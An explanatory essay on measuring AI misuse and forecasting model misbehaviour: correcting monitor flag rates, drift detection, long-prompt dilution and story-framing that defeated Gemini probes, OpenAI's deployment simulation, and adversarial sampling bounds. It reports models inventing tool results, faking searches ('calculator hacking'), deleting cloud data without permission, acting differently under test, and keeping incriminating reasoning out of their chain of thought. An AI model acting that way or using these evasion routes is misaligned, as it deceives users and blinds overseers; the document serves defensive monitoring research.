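Using old labelled data, the company measures how often the monitor assigns each label to requests in each true category. It then measures how often the monitor assigns each label in new traffic, and solves for the true share of each category. With only two categories, harmful and harmless, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which uses the monitor's error rates to correct the share of requests it flags.

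Suppose a monitor for a fairly common kind of misuse has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 2.78% of conversations in January and 3.67% in February. The formula gives a misuse rate of (2.78 − 1)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 2% for January and (3.67 − 1)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 3% for February, so the misuse rate rose by half while the flag rate rose by about a third.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true shares as the data grow, under three conditions. Every category in the new traffic must have appeared in the old labelled data. The monitor must be able to tell the categories apart, because a weak monitor magnifies small measurement errors, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also notes. Harmful and harmless requests must each look the same as before, with only their proportions changing.

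An adversary breaks this last condition by rewording requests. Suppose misuse rises from 2% to 3% in February as before, but the people responsible have learned which phrases to avoid, so recall falls to 60%. The monitor flags 0.6 × 3% + 0.01 × 97% = 2.77% of conversations, almost the same as in January. The formula therefore gives 2%, and the company wrongly concludes that misuse has not risen.

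It can partly check for this by recording more than a yes or no. Suppose the monitor gives high, medium or low scores, and that high and medium scores both count as flags:

| Score | Harmful, January | Harmless, both months | Harmful, February | All traffic, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 20% | 0.79% |
| Medium | 30% | 0.8% | 40% | 1.98% |
| Low | 10% | 99% | 40% | 97.23% |

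The company doesn't know the column for February's harmful conversations, so it uses January's. It calculates a harmful share of about 1% from the high scores and 4% from the medium scores. If only the proportions had changed, the two estimates would agree, apart from random variation. Their disagreement shows that the condition has failed, although neither estimate matches the true share of 3%.

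This check can't detect harmful users whose requests score just as harmless ones do. If a third of the harmful users learn to write such requests, high and medium scores will become rarer in the same proportion, and both calculations will give a harmful share of 2%.

### Why an overall test misses a small harmful group

In the invented service, one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. If that rate tripled, there would be only 2 more harmful conversations in every 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 would have about an 82% chance of containing none of these, and then no test could detect them. A larger sample helps, but it also picks up more ordinary changes, such as students returning from holiday, which can easily hide a small rise in fraud.

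Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, therefore watch several signals separately. Their system monitors online comments for toxicity and updates its classifier if any signal passes its own threshold. The signals are:

- how much the text as a whole has changed, measured by the frequency of short runs of letters
- how common and how severe attacks on people's identity are
- how uncertain the classifier is
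- the average toxicity score and the share of comments flagged as toxic
- the share of all comments that are toxic but missed.

In one experiment, a classifier was trained on earlier comments from a public collection called Civil Comments and tested on 6,500 comments from 2017. The measure of overall change in the text was 0.078, well below its threshold of 0.30. But identity attacks had risen by 3.3 percentage points and missed toxic comments by 1.2 points, while the share of comments flagged had fallen by 0.1 points. Someone tracking only the flagged share would not have noticed that the classifier was missing more toxic comments.

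The choice of thresholds may make the overall measure look worse than it is. In a second experiment, Xin and colleagues trained the classifier on one collection and tested it on DynaHate, a different collection of hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. The overall measure reached only 0.28, still too low to trigger an alarm. A threshold that misses a change of data set is probably too high. The threshold for identity attacks, by contrast, was a rise of only 0.5 points. The paper does not report how often either signal would pass its threshold if nothing had changed.

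When a signal triggers an update, the system retrains a small part of the classifier on 800 recent comments. These are mostly toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss, with some harmless ones that it is likely to flag and some borderline cases. The table shows the share of toxic comments the classifier caught:

| | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 84.5% | 71.1% |
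| 800 random comments, half of them toxic | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| 800 selected comments | 87.8% | 85.2% |

Most of the gain on DynaHate came from updating the classifier at all, since updating it on random comments worked nearly as well as updating it on selected ones. Some of the gain may also have come from a new decision threshold rather than from retraining, because Xin and colleagues reset the threshold on new data for the updated classifiers but not for the original one. Even after the update, the classifier classified only 60% of DynaHate comments correctly.

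The approach is harder to use on live traffic. A company can't count missed toxic comments directly, because it doesn't know which they are. Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead. About half of the Civil Comments test set was toxic, but a harmful group in live traffic may make up only one conversation in 10,000. A company can also watch only the groups that someone has thought to define.

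### How longer prompts defeated Gemini's probes

A monitor can start to fail simply because prompts get longer. Kramár and colleagues found this with their Gemini probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes for each token of a prompt. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results to get a score for each token, and averages the scores over the prompt.

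Averaging token scores works badly when a harmful request is a small part of a long prompt. Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of 8 and each ordinary token −1, and flags any prompt that averages above zero. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages 3.5, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens appear among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses them.

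The team tried using the highest score instead of the average, which keeps a short harmful passage from being diluted. But a long harmless prompt is much more likely than a short one to contain a misleadingly high score, and one version of this probe flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The probe they selected for further tests takes a weighted average of the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

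In the table, an *attention probe* learns which tokens to weight more heavily in its average. The long prompts were synthetic, made by adding computer code to shorter requests, and often exceeded 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 48% |
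| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% | 36% | 43% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% | 29% | 36% |
| Selected sliding-window probe | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 21% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The sliding-window probe got almost the same result when trained only on short prompts. Neither method helped much with the disguised attacks, in which another Gemini model had rewritten each harmful request as part of a story. The full language model handled these considerably better than the probes did.

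A company can use figures like these to predict when a monitor will get worse. The attention probe misses about 14% of all attacks if 5% of them are long, and 49% if half are. Recall falls as the share of long attacks grows, even if nobody is trying to evade the monitor, so the label-shift formula would again give too low a rate. Prompt length is easy to record, so it makes sense to track it alongside the flags.

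### What to do after a change

The response that takes the least work is to reweight old reviews to match the new traffic. Suppose reviewers found harm in 10 of every 10,000 long conversations and 1 of every 10,000 short ones. If long conversations grow from 5% of traffic to 20%, the estimated rate of harm rises from 1.45 to 2.8 per 10,000. This assumes that long conversations are as dangerous as before. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of requests that didn't exist at the time of the reviews.

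Reviewers can avoid that assumption by labelling a random sample of new conversations to estimate the new rate of harm. They can then read extra conversations that look unlike the old traffic. Rabanser and colleagues labelled unfamiliar images to judge whether a change was damaging their classifier. They needed to label only a hundredth to a thousandth as many images as they had used to detect the change.

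If the monitor has become worse, the company can retrain it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels reduced the share it missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and worked as well as retraining on human labels.

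Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if each new jailbreak resembles an earlier one closely enough for the detector to recognise it. If the detector labels a new jailbreak as harmless, retraining will reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were not adapting to the detector, and acknowledge that this method fails on completely new attacks.

They built a second system to find those. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it came with and tries the jailbreak with other questions known to be harmful. If the model answers them, the jailbreak works. This system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and raised more false alarms, but it found some that the retrained detector had missed.

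A company also has to decide how far back its data should go. Suppose it reviews 1,000 random conversations a month, and a kind of misuse stays at 2% for 11 months before jumping to 3%. A year of reviews gives an estimate of about 2.1%, give or take 0.3 points, which is precise but out of date. The latest month alone gives about 3%, give or take 1.1 points, which is centred on the current rate but too imprecise to show convincingly that the rate has changed.

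If a company compares each week's traffic only with the week before, a slow change may never trigger an alarm, even if the traffic looks completely different after a year. Also comparing each week with an older, fixed reference makes gradual changes easier to see. Companies that delete conversations after 30 days could still keep monthly counts of the monitor's scores as that reference.

### When flags fall

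For rare harms, a fall in flags may be almost no evidence that there are fewer harmful users. The invented service's monitor catches 9,000 harmful conversations a month and wrongly flags about a million harmless ones. If every harmful user left, the number of flags would fall by less than 1%, so a large fall would almost certainly come from a change in harmless requests or in the monitor itself. The company should therefore have reviewers check a random sample of flags each month to estimate how many of that month's flags are correct.

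Even a fall in correct flags has several possible explanations:

| What may have happened | What else the company would see |
|---|---|
| People attempted less harm | Random reviews also find less harm in unflagged conversations, and reports from outside fall |
| Harmless traffic grew | Correct flags fall as a share of traffic but not in number |
| Harmful users left, or moved to traffic the company can't sample | Accounts flagged in the past go quiet, but reports from outside may continue |
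| Harmful users disguised their requests better | Accounts flagged in the past stay active, and reviewers find harm in their unflagged conversations |
| The company changed the monitor | The old version still flags as much of the new traffic as before |

The second explanation is easy to overlook when a service is growing. ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold in a year. If the number of harmful messages had stayed the same, their share would have fallen by 83%.

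Disguise is the hardest explanation to test. A random sample of unflagged conversations can reveal it only if the harm is fairly common. For rare harms, reviewers will usually learn more from the unflagged conversations of accounts with confirmed past harmful use, if the company has left some of those accounts open. They can also rewrite known harmful requests and measure how many the monitor catches, though this tests only the disguises they can think of. If a disguise also fools the reviewers, the company may learn of it only from outsiders, such as a bank that traces a fraud to messages the company's model wrote.

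## How well does past traffic predict what a new model will do?

When a company replaces its model, the rates it has measured apply to the old one. It can measure again on new traffic, but by then users have already encountered the new model's faults. In June 2026 OpenAI published *deployment simulation*, a method for estimating some of these rates before release. It estimates how often the model gives bad replies, such as helping with a crime or falsely claiming to have finished a task, rather than how many users are harmful.

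### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Language models with fixed instructions, called *graders*, label the replies for each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share they flag is the forecast.
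5. After release, the same graders label the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model to draft a sales report and then to check the figures against a website. The new model receives the conversation up to and including the second request, with the old model's draft in it, and answers only that request. If the new model claims to have checked a website it never opened, a grader should flag the reply.

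Models often recognise artificial tests and may behave differently in them, which is another reason to use real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from standard tests.

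### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and nine are faults such as inventing the results of a web search.

The researchers first asked whether the simulation could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They could compare the two on nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds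 of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

The gap between 92% and 54% partly reflects how the study scored extremism. No model gave a bad reply to any of the difficult extremism prompts, so that test predicted no change for all three releases and was wrong each time. The simulation was right all three times, but on very little evidence. Its predicted rise with GPT-5.4, from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, is about one extra conversation in a sample of 200,000. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven.

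Predicting the actual rates was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
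| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted this behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across all its forecasts, meaning that a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. But going by the published rates, you would get almost the same median error for GPT-5.4 by assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2.

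The study's main statistical test also found no overall advantage over that assumption. For each kind of misbehaviour, it scored a forecast *p* against the real rate *q* with

loss = −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

The simulation had a lower (better) loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time (*p* = 0.66). The formula gives common behaviours more weight, so the simulation's higher loss on untrue facts roughly cancelled its lower loss on tool results. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference in average loss.

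The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This result is of limited use, because nobody knows before release which rates will change, and the no-change assumption is bound to do badly on the ones that do. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs warning of large increases, which the no-change assumption can never provide. The simulation correctly predicted that invented tool results would triple.

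The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also only partly made in advance. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April, the day before they looked at the real rates. After looking, they corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against. In the final version, the simulation estimated rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did (*p* = 0.047), but the paper does not treat this as confirmed. With the original March forecasts, the *p*-value was 0.13. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were made in hindsight, as was the finding that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it.

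### Changed traffic or an unrealistic test

A forecast can fail because users start sending different requests, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these, the researchers measured GPT-5.4's misbehaviour in three ways. The rates below are invented:

| Openings taken from | Where GPT-5.4 replies | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's traffic | Simulation (the forecast) | 10 |
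| GPT-5.4's traffic | Simulation | 12 |
| GPT-5.4's traffic | Real use | 30 |

Between the first two rows, only the openings change, so changed traffic accounts for a factor of 1.2. Between the last two, only the setting changes, so the unrealistic simulation accounts for a factor of 2.5. Multiplying them gives the total error:

30/10 = 12/10 × 30/12 = 1.2 × 2.5 = 3

The two errors can also cancel. If the real rate had been 10, the forecast would have been exactly right, but only by luck.

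The unrealistic simulation caused most of the largest errors. The worst error was 21×, but with a perfect simulation the worst would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, a difference they say they have since fixed.

This is fairly encouraging about distribution shift, since changes in traffic alone did not make any forecast wildly wrong. But it covers only one release, and the GPT-5.2 sample ended only about six weeks before the GPT-5.4 sample began. The models were also similar enough that people could use them in much the same way. Over a longer period, the year to mid-2025, ChatGPT's mix of topics changed a lot.

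The researchers took their openings from long periods of past traffic, hoping to cover seasonal changes, but later found that this may have been a mistake. For a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between one model and the next, though the largest changes were between models. This suggests using only the most recent traffic, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so those changes, rather than users, may have caused some of the variation.

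Improvements to the simulation have made its past forecasts harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. By the time it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what had happened. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error from the simulated setting alone was still 1.5×. OpenAI compared simulated GPT-5.6 with simulated GPT-5.5 so that some of the error would affect both and cancel out.

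### Agents and new products

A chat reply usually depends on the conversation before it, which the researchers have. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on the state of files and online services at that moment. The researchers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to predict.

The researchers instead had another language model make up the tool results, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given its coding agent, Codex. A judge model then had to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. At first, the simulated version fooled it 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model more to work from, including the original task record, a copy of the code from that date, past tool results and read-only access to some services. This raised the figure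 to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

A convincing simulation could still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, but some evidence suggests that it can correctly predict whether the rate will rise or fall. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI predicted from simulated tasks that the model would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. It saw increases of similar size when employees used the model. But some of the simulated tasks started from employees' work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6, so OpenAI did not base its prediction on the old model's traffic alone.

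OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6. But Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6's misbehaviour from its chain of thought. If it judged Astra the same way, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour was harder to see.

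OpenAI warns that results from its employees' tasks do not directly measure safety for customers. Predictions for a new product are even less certain, because there may be no similar traffic to replay. In September 2026, OpenAI added always-on agents called dots to its account of Astra's safety. Ordinary chats, in which the model waits for each message, would probably not predict well what such agents do.

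### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Only the developer can replay its private traffic, but anyone can replay the public WildChat collection. WildChat's users, however, are not typical of ChatGPT's. OpenAI's researchers used the version that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

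The average error with WildChat was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private traffic. That difference is surprisingly small, given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old. WildChat was less useful for choosing between models. Its predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some forecasts also miss by much more than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could therefore easily mean a real rate of 1 or 100. But WildChat did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use.

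Sheahan and Carroll report the largest errors in six categories they associate with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme cases probably inflate this figure, since the average error across all the misalignment categories, including these six, was only 3.6×. Still, it makes sense that WildChat would predict these six categories poorly, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

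Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When the graders in the original study worked without it, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, which could be due to chance. But some faults are much harder to judge without it. For example, a grader may miss that a model is hiding its doubts if it can't see the reasoning where the model expressed them. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, the error for this category roughly tripled.

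WildChat also allows comparisons between companies, which never share their private traffic with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. For 11 of the models, they compared the resulting ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This may mean that how models behave in ordinary conversations is related to how they behave in dangerous situations, or that both methods mostly measure common faults, such as carelessness with facts. GPT-5.4 may also rate OpenAI's models too generously. Using another judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was an OpenAI model too.

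An outside evaluator could reasonably use WildChat to look for common faults and roughly estimate how often they occur. But OpenAI has checked these estimates only against ChatGPT, the source of WildChat's conversations, and they may be less accurate for Claude or Gemini. Other companies could test this by replaying WildChat with their own models and publishing how far the results differ from the rates in their real traffic, without releasing any private conversations.

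### Harms that old conversations can't contain

A forecast combines two things for each type of request *k*:

forecast rate = Σₖ (share of old traffic that is type *k*) × (how often the new model misbehaves on type *k*)

The simulation measures how often the new model responds badly to each kind of request, but assumes that users make those requests as often as before. Suppose one message in a million asks for a kind of hacking that the old model can't do, and the new model helps with 20% of these requests. The forecast is 0.02 bad replies per 100,000 messages. If people discover that the new model is good at this and ask 100 times as often, the real rate will be 2 per 100,000, even if the simulation measured the model's behaviour perfectly.

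This could easily happen with a more capable model. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. People had much less reason to ask for this when models couldn't do it. The researchers warn that they haven't shown the method can cope with a sudden change in what models can do. Some failures may come to light only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using models to find them from the way users respond.

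The simulation also stops after one reply. Suppose someone asked the old model for help with a fraud and gave up when it refused. If the new model answered part of the request, he might ask for the rest, but the simulation would include only the first answer. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates, but an average over ordinary users could hide a large effect on the few who keep trying.

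Checking the forecast after release can't reveal harm in traffic that the study excludes both before and after release. The study leaves out business, API and temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If the simulation predicts 5 bad replies per 100,000 and the researchers later find that rate in the traffic they sample, the forecast will look accurate even if the rate among API customers is 50 per 100,000. Similarly, if the graders miss half of all bad replies both before and after release, the two rates will match, but both will be half the true rate.

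## Can a random sample stay representative when an adversary chooses the traffic?

The error calculations so far assume that users send the same requests whichever conversations reviewers read, but some users will adapt. A fraudster who loses two of his ten accounts may guess what reviewers saw and change what he sends from the other eight. Later traffic then depends partly on which conversations were randomly sampled earlier, so the usual proofs that a random sample resembles the traffic no longer apply.

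Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, studied this problem as a game between an *adversary*, who chooses the traffic, and a *sampler*, a program that keeps a small part of it. Each round has three steps:

1. The adversary sends an item, using everything he has seen so far to choose it.
2. The sampler decides at random whether to keep the item, and may discard an older one.
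3. The adversary sees the whole current sample.

The adversary wins if the final sample is not representative of all the traffic he sent. He has unlimited computing power and knows the sampling method, but he can't predict the sampler's random choices.

Real actors are much weaker than the adversary in the game. They send a small part of the traffic and never see the sample, though they may infer something from a closed account. A guarantee that holds in the game therefore holds against them too. It also covers unintended changes. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) points out that a system's outputs often influence its later inputs without any malice. For example, a company that closes accounts after reading a sample changes the traffic it will sample next.

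### Bernoulli and reservoir sampling

*Bernoulli sampling* keeps each item with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. With *p* = 1/5,000, it would keep about 20,000 of the invented service's 100 million conversations, though the exact number would vary by a hundred or so.

*Reservoir sampling* keeps exactly *k* items, even when the number that will arrive isn't known in advance. It keeps the first *k*. After that, it keeps item number *i* with probability *k*/*i*, replacing one of its current *k* items at random.

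Suppose *k* is 2 and four conversations arrive. The sampler keeps the first two. The third enters with probability 2/3, replacing one of them at random. The fourth enters with probability 2/4 and, if it enters, is equally likely to replace either conversation in the sample. So the third ends up in the sample with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, as does each of the others. A company could use this method to keep a fair sample of a month's traffic while storing only *k* conversations at a time.

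### What "representative" means

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev start with a list of groups, such as "conversations about chemistry" or "conversations in Spanish". The groups can overlap. A sample is representative to within ε if, for every group *G* on the list,

|share of *G* in the sample − share of *G* in the stream| ≤ ε

The stream is everything the adversary sent. If ε is one percentage point and 24% of the stream is about writing, then between 23% and 25% of the sample must be about writing. The same must hold for every other group, so the adversary wins by pushing just one group's share of the sample outside its range.

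### How an adversary can ruin a sample

In the paper's simplest attack, the items are numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary always sends the midpoint of his current range, starting with 0.5. If the sampler keeps the number, he moves to the upper half of the range. If not, he moves to the lower half. Here are six rounds in which the sampler happens to keep two numbers:

| Round | Range | Number sent | Kept? |
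|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | No |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 | No |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.28125 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 | 0.296875 | No |

The sample contains 0.25 and 0.28125, the two smallest numbers in the stream. Each new number is larger than every number the sampler has kept and smaller than every number it has rejected, so a Bernoulli sample always ends up with the smallest numbers. Numbers up to 0.28125 make up a third of this stream but all of the sample.

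Reservoir sampling does only slightly better. Over a stream of 100 million items, a reservoir of 20,000 would admit about 190,000 at some point. The attack ensures that these are the smallest items in the stream, so the final sample would come entirely from the bottom 0.2%.

However, the range halves in every round, so each number needs one more binary digit than the last. By the end of a stream of 100 million items, the adversary would be sending numbers 100 million binary digits long. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also give a version that needs shorter numbers. The sampler rejects most items, so the adversary cuts the range near its top instead of in the middle and loses little of it after each rejection. Even so, their proof for a Bernoulli sample of about 20,000 from 100 million items requires roughly 10^960,000 different numbers to choose from, with a group for each.

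The attack could in principle work on text, because prompts can be sorted alphabetically and another prompt can always fit between any two. But it would distort groups such as "prompts that come before the letter M in the alphabet", which a safety team has no reason to measure.

### How large a sample is enough

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that no attack succeeds often if the list of groups is short enough for the size of the sample. Let |R| be the number of groups and δ the chance of failure that the company will accept. A reservoir sample is representative to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

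k ≥ 2 × (ln|R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

The proof starts with a single group. Suppose a Bernoulli sampler keeps one item in 100. To estimate how many items in the group the adversary has sent, count each kept item as 100. Now keep a running score, the estimate minus the true number. When the adversary sends an item from the group, the score rises by 99 if the sampler keeps the item and falls by 1 if it doesn't. The average change is

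0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0

An item from outside the group leaves the score unchanged. The adversary is therefore like a gambler who can choose when to bet, but only on fair bets. He can base his choices on every earlier result, but he can't make the score rise or fall on average. This kind of process is called a *martingale*, and mathematicians have good bounds on how far one is likely to move from its starting point.

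For reservoir sampling the score is slightly different, but the argument is the same. The chance that any given group's share is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−ε²k/2). With |R| groups, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most |R| times that bound. Setting this new bound equal to δ and solving for *k* gives the formula.

The halving attack succeeds despite the fair bets because the adversary doesn't have to choose a group in advance. The sample is very unlikely to badly misrepresent any particular group, but the adversary has so many groups to choose from that it always badly misrepresents at least one.

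With 10,000 groups and ε and δ both at 1%, the formula gives

k ≥ 2 × (9.21 + 5.30) / 0.0001 ≈ 290,000

Some other sizes, all with a 1% chance of failure, are:

| Groups | ε (percentage points) | Sample size that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 106,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 290,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 520,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 29 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.9 billion |

Adding groups increases the required sample only slightly, because the formula uses the logarithm of their number. Reducing ε tenfold, however, requires a sample 100 times as large. The required sample doesn't depend on the length of the stream, so 290,000 conversations would be enough for a service of any size. But the invented service can closely review only 20,000 conversations a month. With 10,000 groups, a sample of that size is guaranteed to be accurate only to within about 3.8 percentage points.

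These sample sizes are sufficient, but a smaller sample may often be enough. The formula has to cover the worst case, including groups that make up half of the traffic, where chance error is largest. In fixed traffic, a sample of 290,000 conversations would typically measure a group with a 0.01% share to within about 0.002 percentage points, while the formula guarantees only one percentage point. The bound for Bernoulli sampling is looser still, mostly because of the way the proof works. For 10,000 groups and a maximum error of one percentage point, it gives a sample size of about 1.5 million conversations.

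### Rare groups

An error of one percentage point is useless to a safety team if the harm makes up 0.01% of traffic, because the sample could contain none of it and still count as representative. Asking for an error of 0.01 points doesn't help either, because that would require a sample of 2.9 billion conversations, 29 times the number the invented service receives in a month.

It makes more sense to ask for an error that is small relative to the group. Har-Peled (2009), in *Carnival of Samplings*, surveys guarantees of this kind. The company chooses a minimum share *s* and a relative error *r*. The sample must measure the share of every group above *s* to within a fraction *r* of its true value, and must never make a smaller group look larger than (1 + *r*) × *s*. Leaving out logarithmic factors, this takes a sample of about

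1 / (r² × s)

A company could get the same precision by requiring an absolute error of *r* × *s* for every group, as *Relative (p,ε)-Approximations in Geometry* (2009) notes. That would take about 1/(*r* × *s*)² conversations, which is 1/*s* times as many as the relative version needs. For groups with a share of at least 0.01%, that is about 10,000 times as many.

Suppose the company has 10,000 groups and wants to estimate every share above 0.01% to within 20% of its true value, with a 1% chance of failure. A standard bound for fixed traffic gives a sample of about 8 million conversations, compared with 73 billion from the absolute-error formula. Automated review could handle 8 million, but that is still 400 times what the invented service's reviewers can read.

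Har-Peled's results assume the traffic is fixed in advance. For Bernoulli sampling, a somewhat larger sample should give a similar guarantee against an adaptive adversary. The adversary can decide how many conversations to add to a group but cannot influence which of them the sampler keeps.

The same reasoning shows how many conversations a company needs to sample if it only wants to notice each group. If the sampler keeps each conversation with probability *p*, the chance that it misses all *m* conversations from one group is at most (1 − p)^m, however the adversary times them. An average sample of about 138,000 conversations is enough for a 99% chance of including at least one from each of 10,000 groups that each make up at least 0.01% of traffic. For groups as rare as one conversation in 100,000, the figure rises to 1.4 million. One example may be enough to alert staff to a new scam, if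 they can tell that it is one.

### Checking the sample along the way

The theorem covers the sample only at the end of the stream, but a company may want to look at it every day. The simplest extension is to divide the permitted chance of failure among all the moments when someone might look. For *n* items, this adds ln *n* to the bracket in the formula. For 100 million conversations and the 10,000 groups above, the required sample size grows from 290,000 to about 660,000.

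Ben-Eliezer and Yogev use a less wasteful method that tests the sample only at checkpoints, placed each time the stream grows by a fraction ε/4. Between two checkpoints, neither the stream nor the reservoir is likely to change enough to matter. This replaces ln *n* (18.4 here) with ln ln *n* (2.9) plus a term for ε. They don't give the constant that multiplies the result, so the result doesn't give an exact sample size.

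Bernoulli sampling can't offer this guarantee. After the first conversation arrives, the sample is probably still empty, so it represents nothing.

A reservoir represents everything since the stream began, so a company that wants to see recent changes should start a new one each day or week.

### When the number of groups doesn't matter

Counting groups is a crude way to measure how far an adversary can skew a sample. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon et al., 2021) replaces the logarithm of the number of groups with the *Littlestone dimension*, which is defined by a guessing game. An opponent secretly picks a group from the list, then shows a player one item at a time. The player guesses whether each item belongs to the group and then hears the answer. The Littlestone dimension is the number of wrong guesses the opponent can force on even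 the best player.

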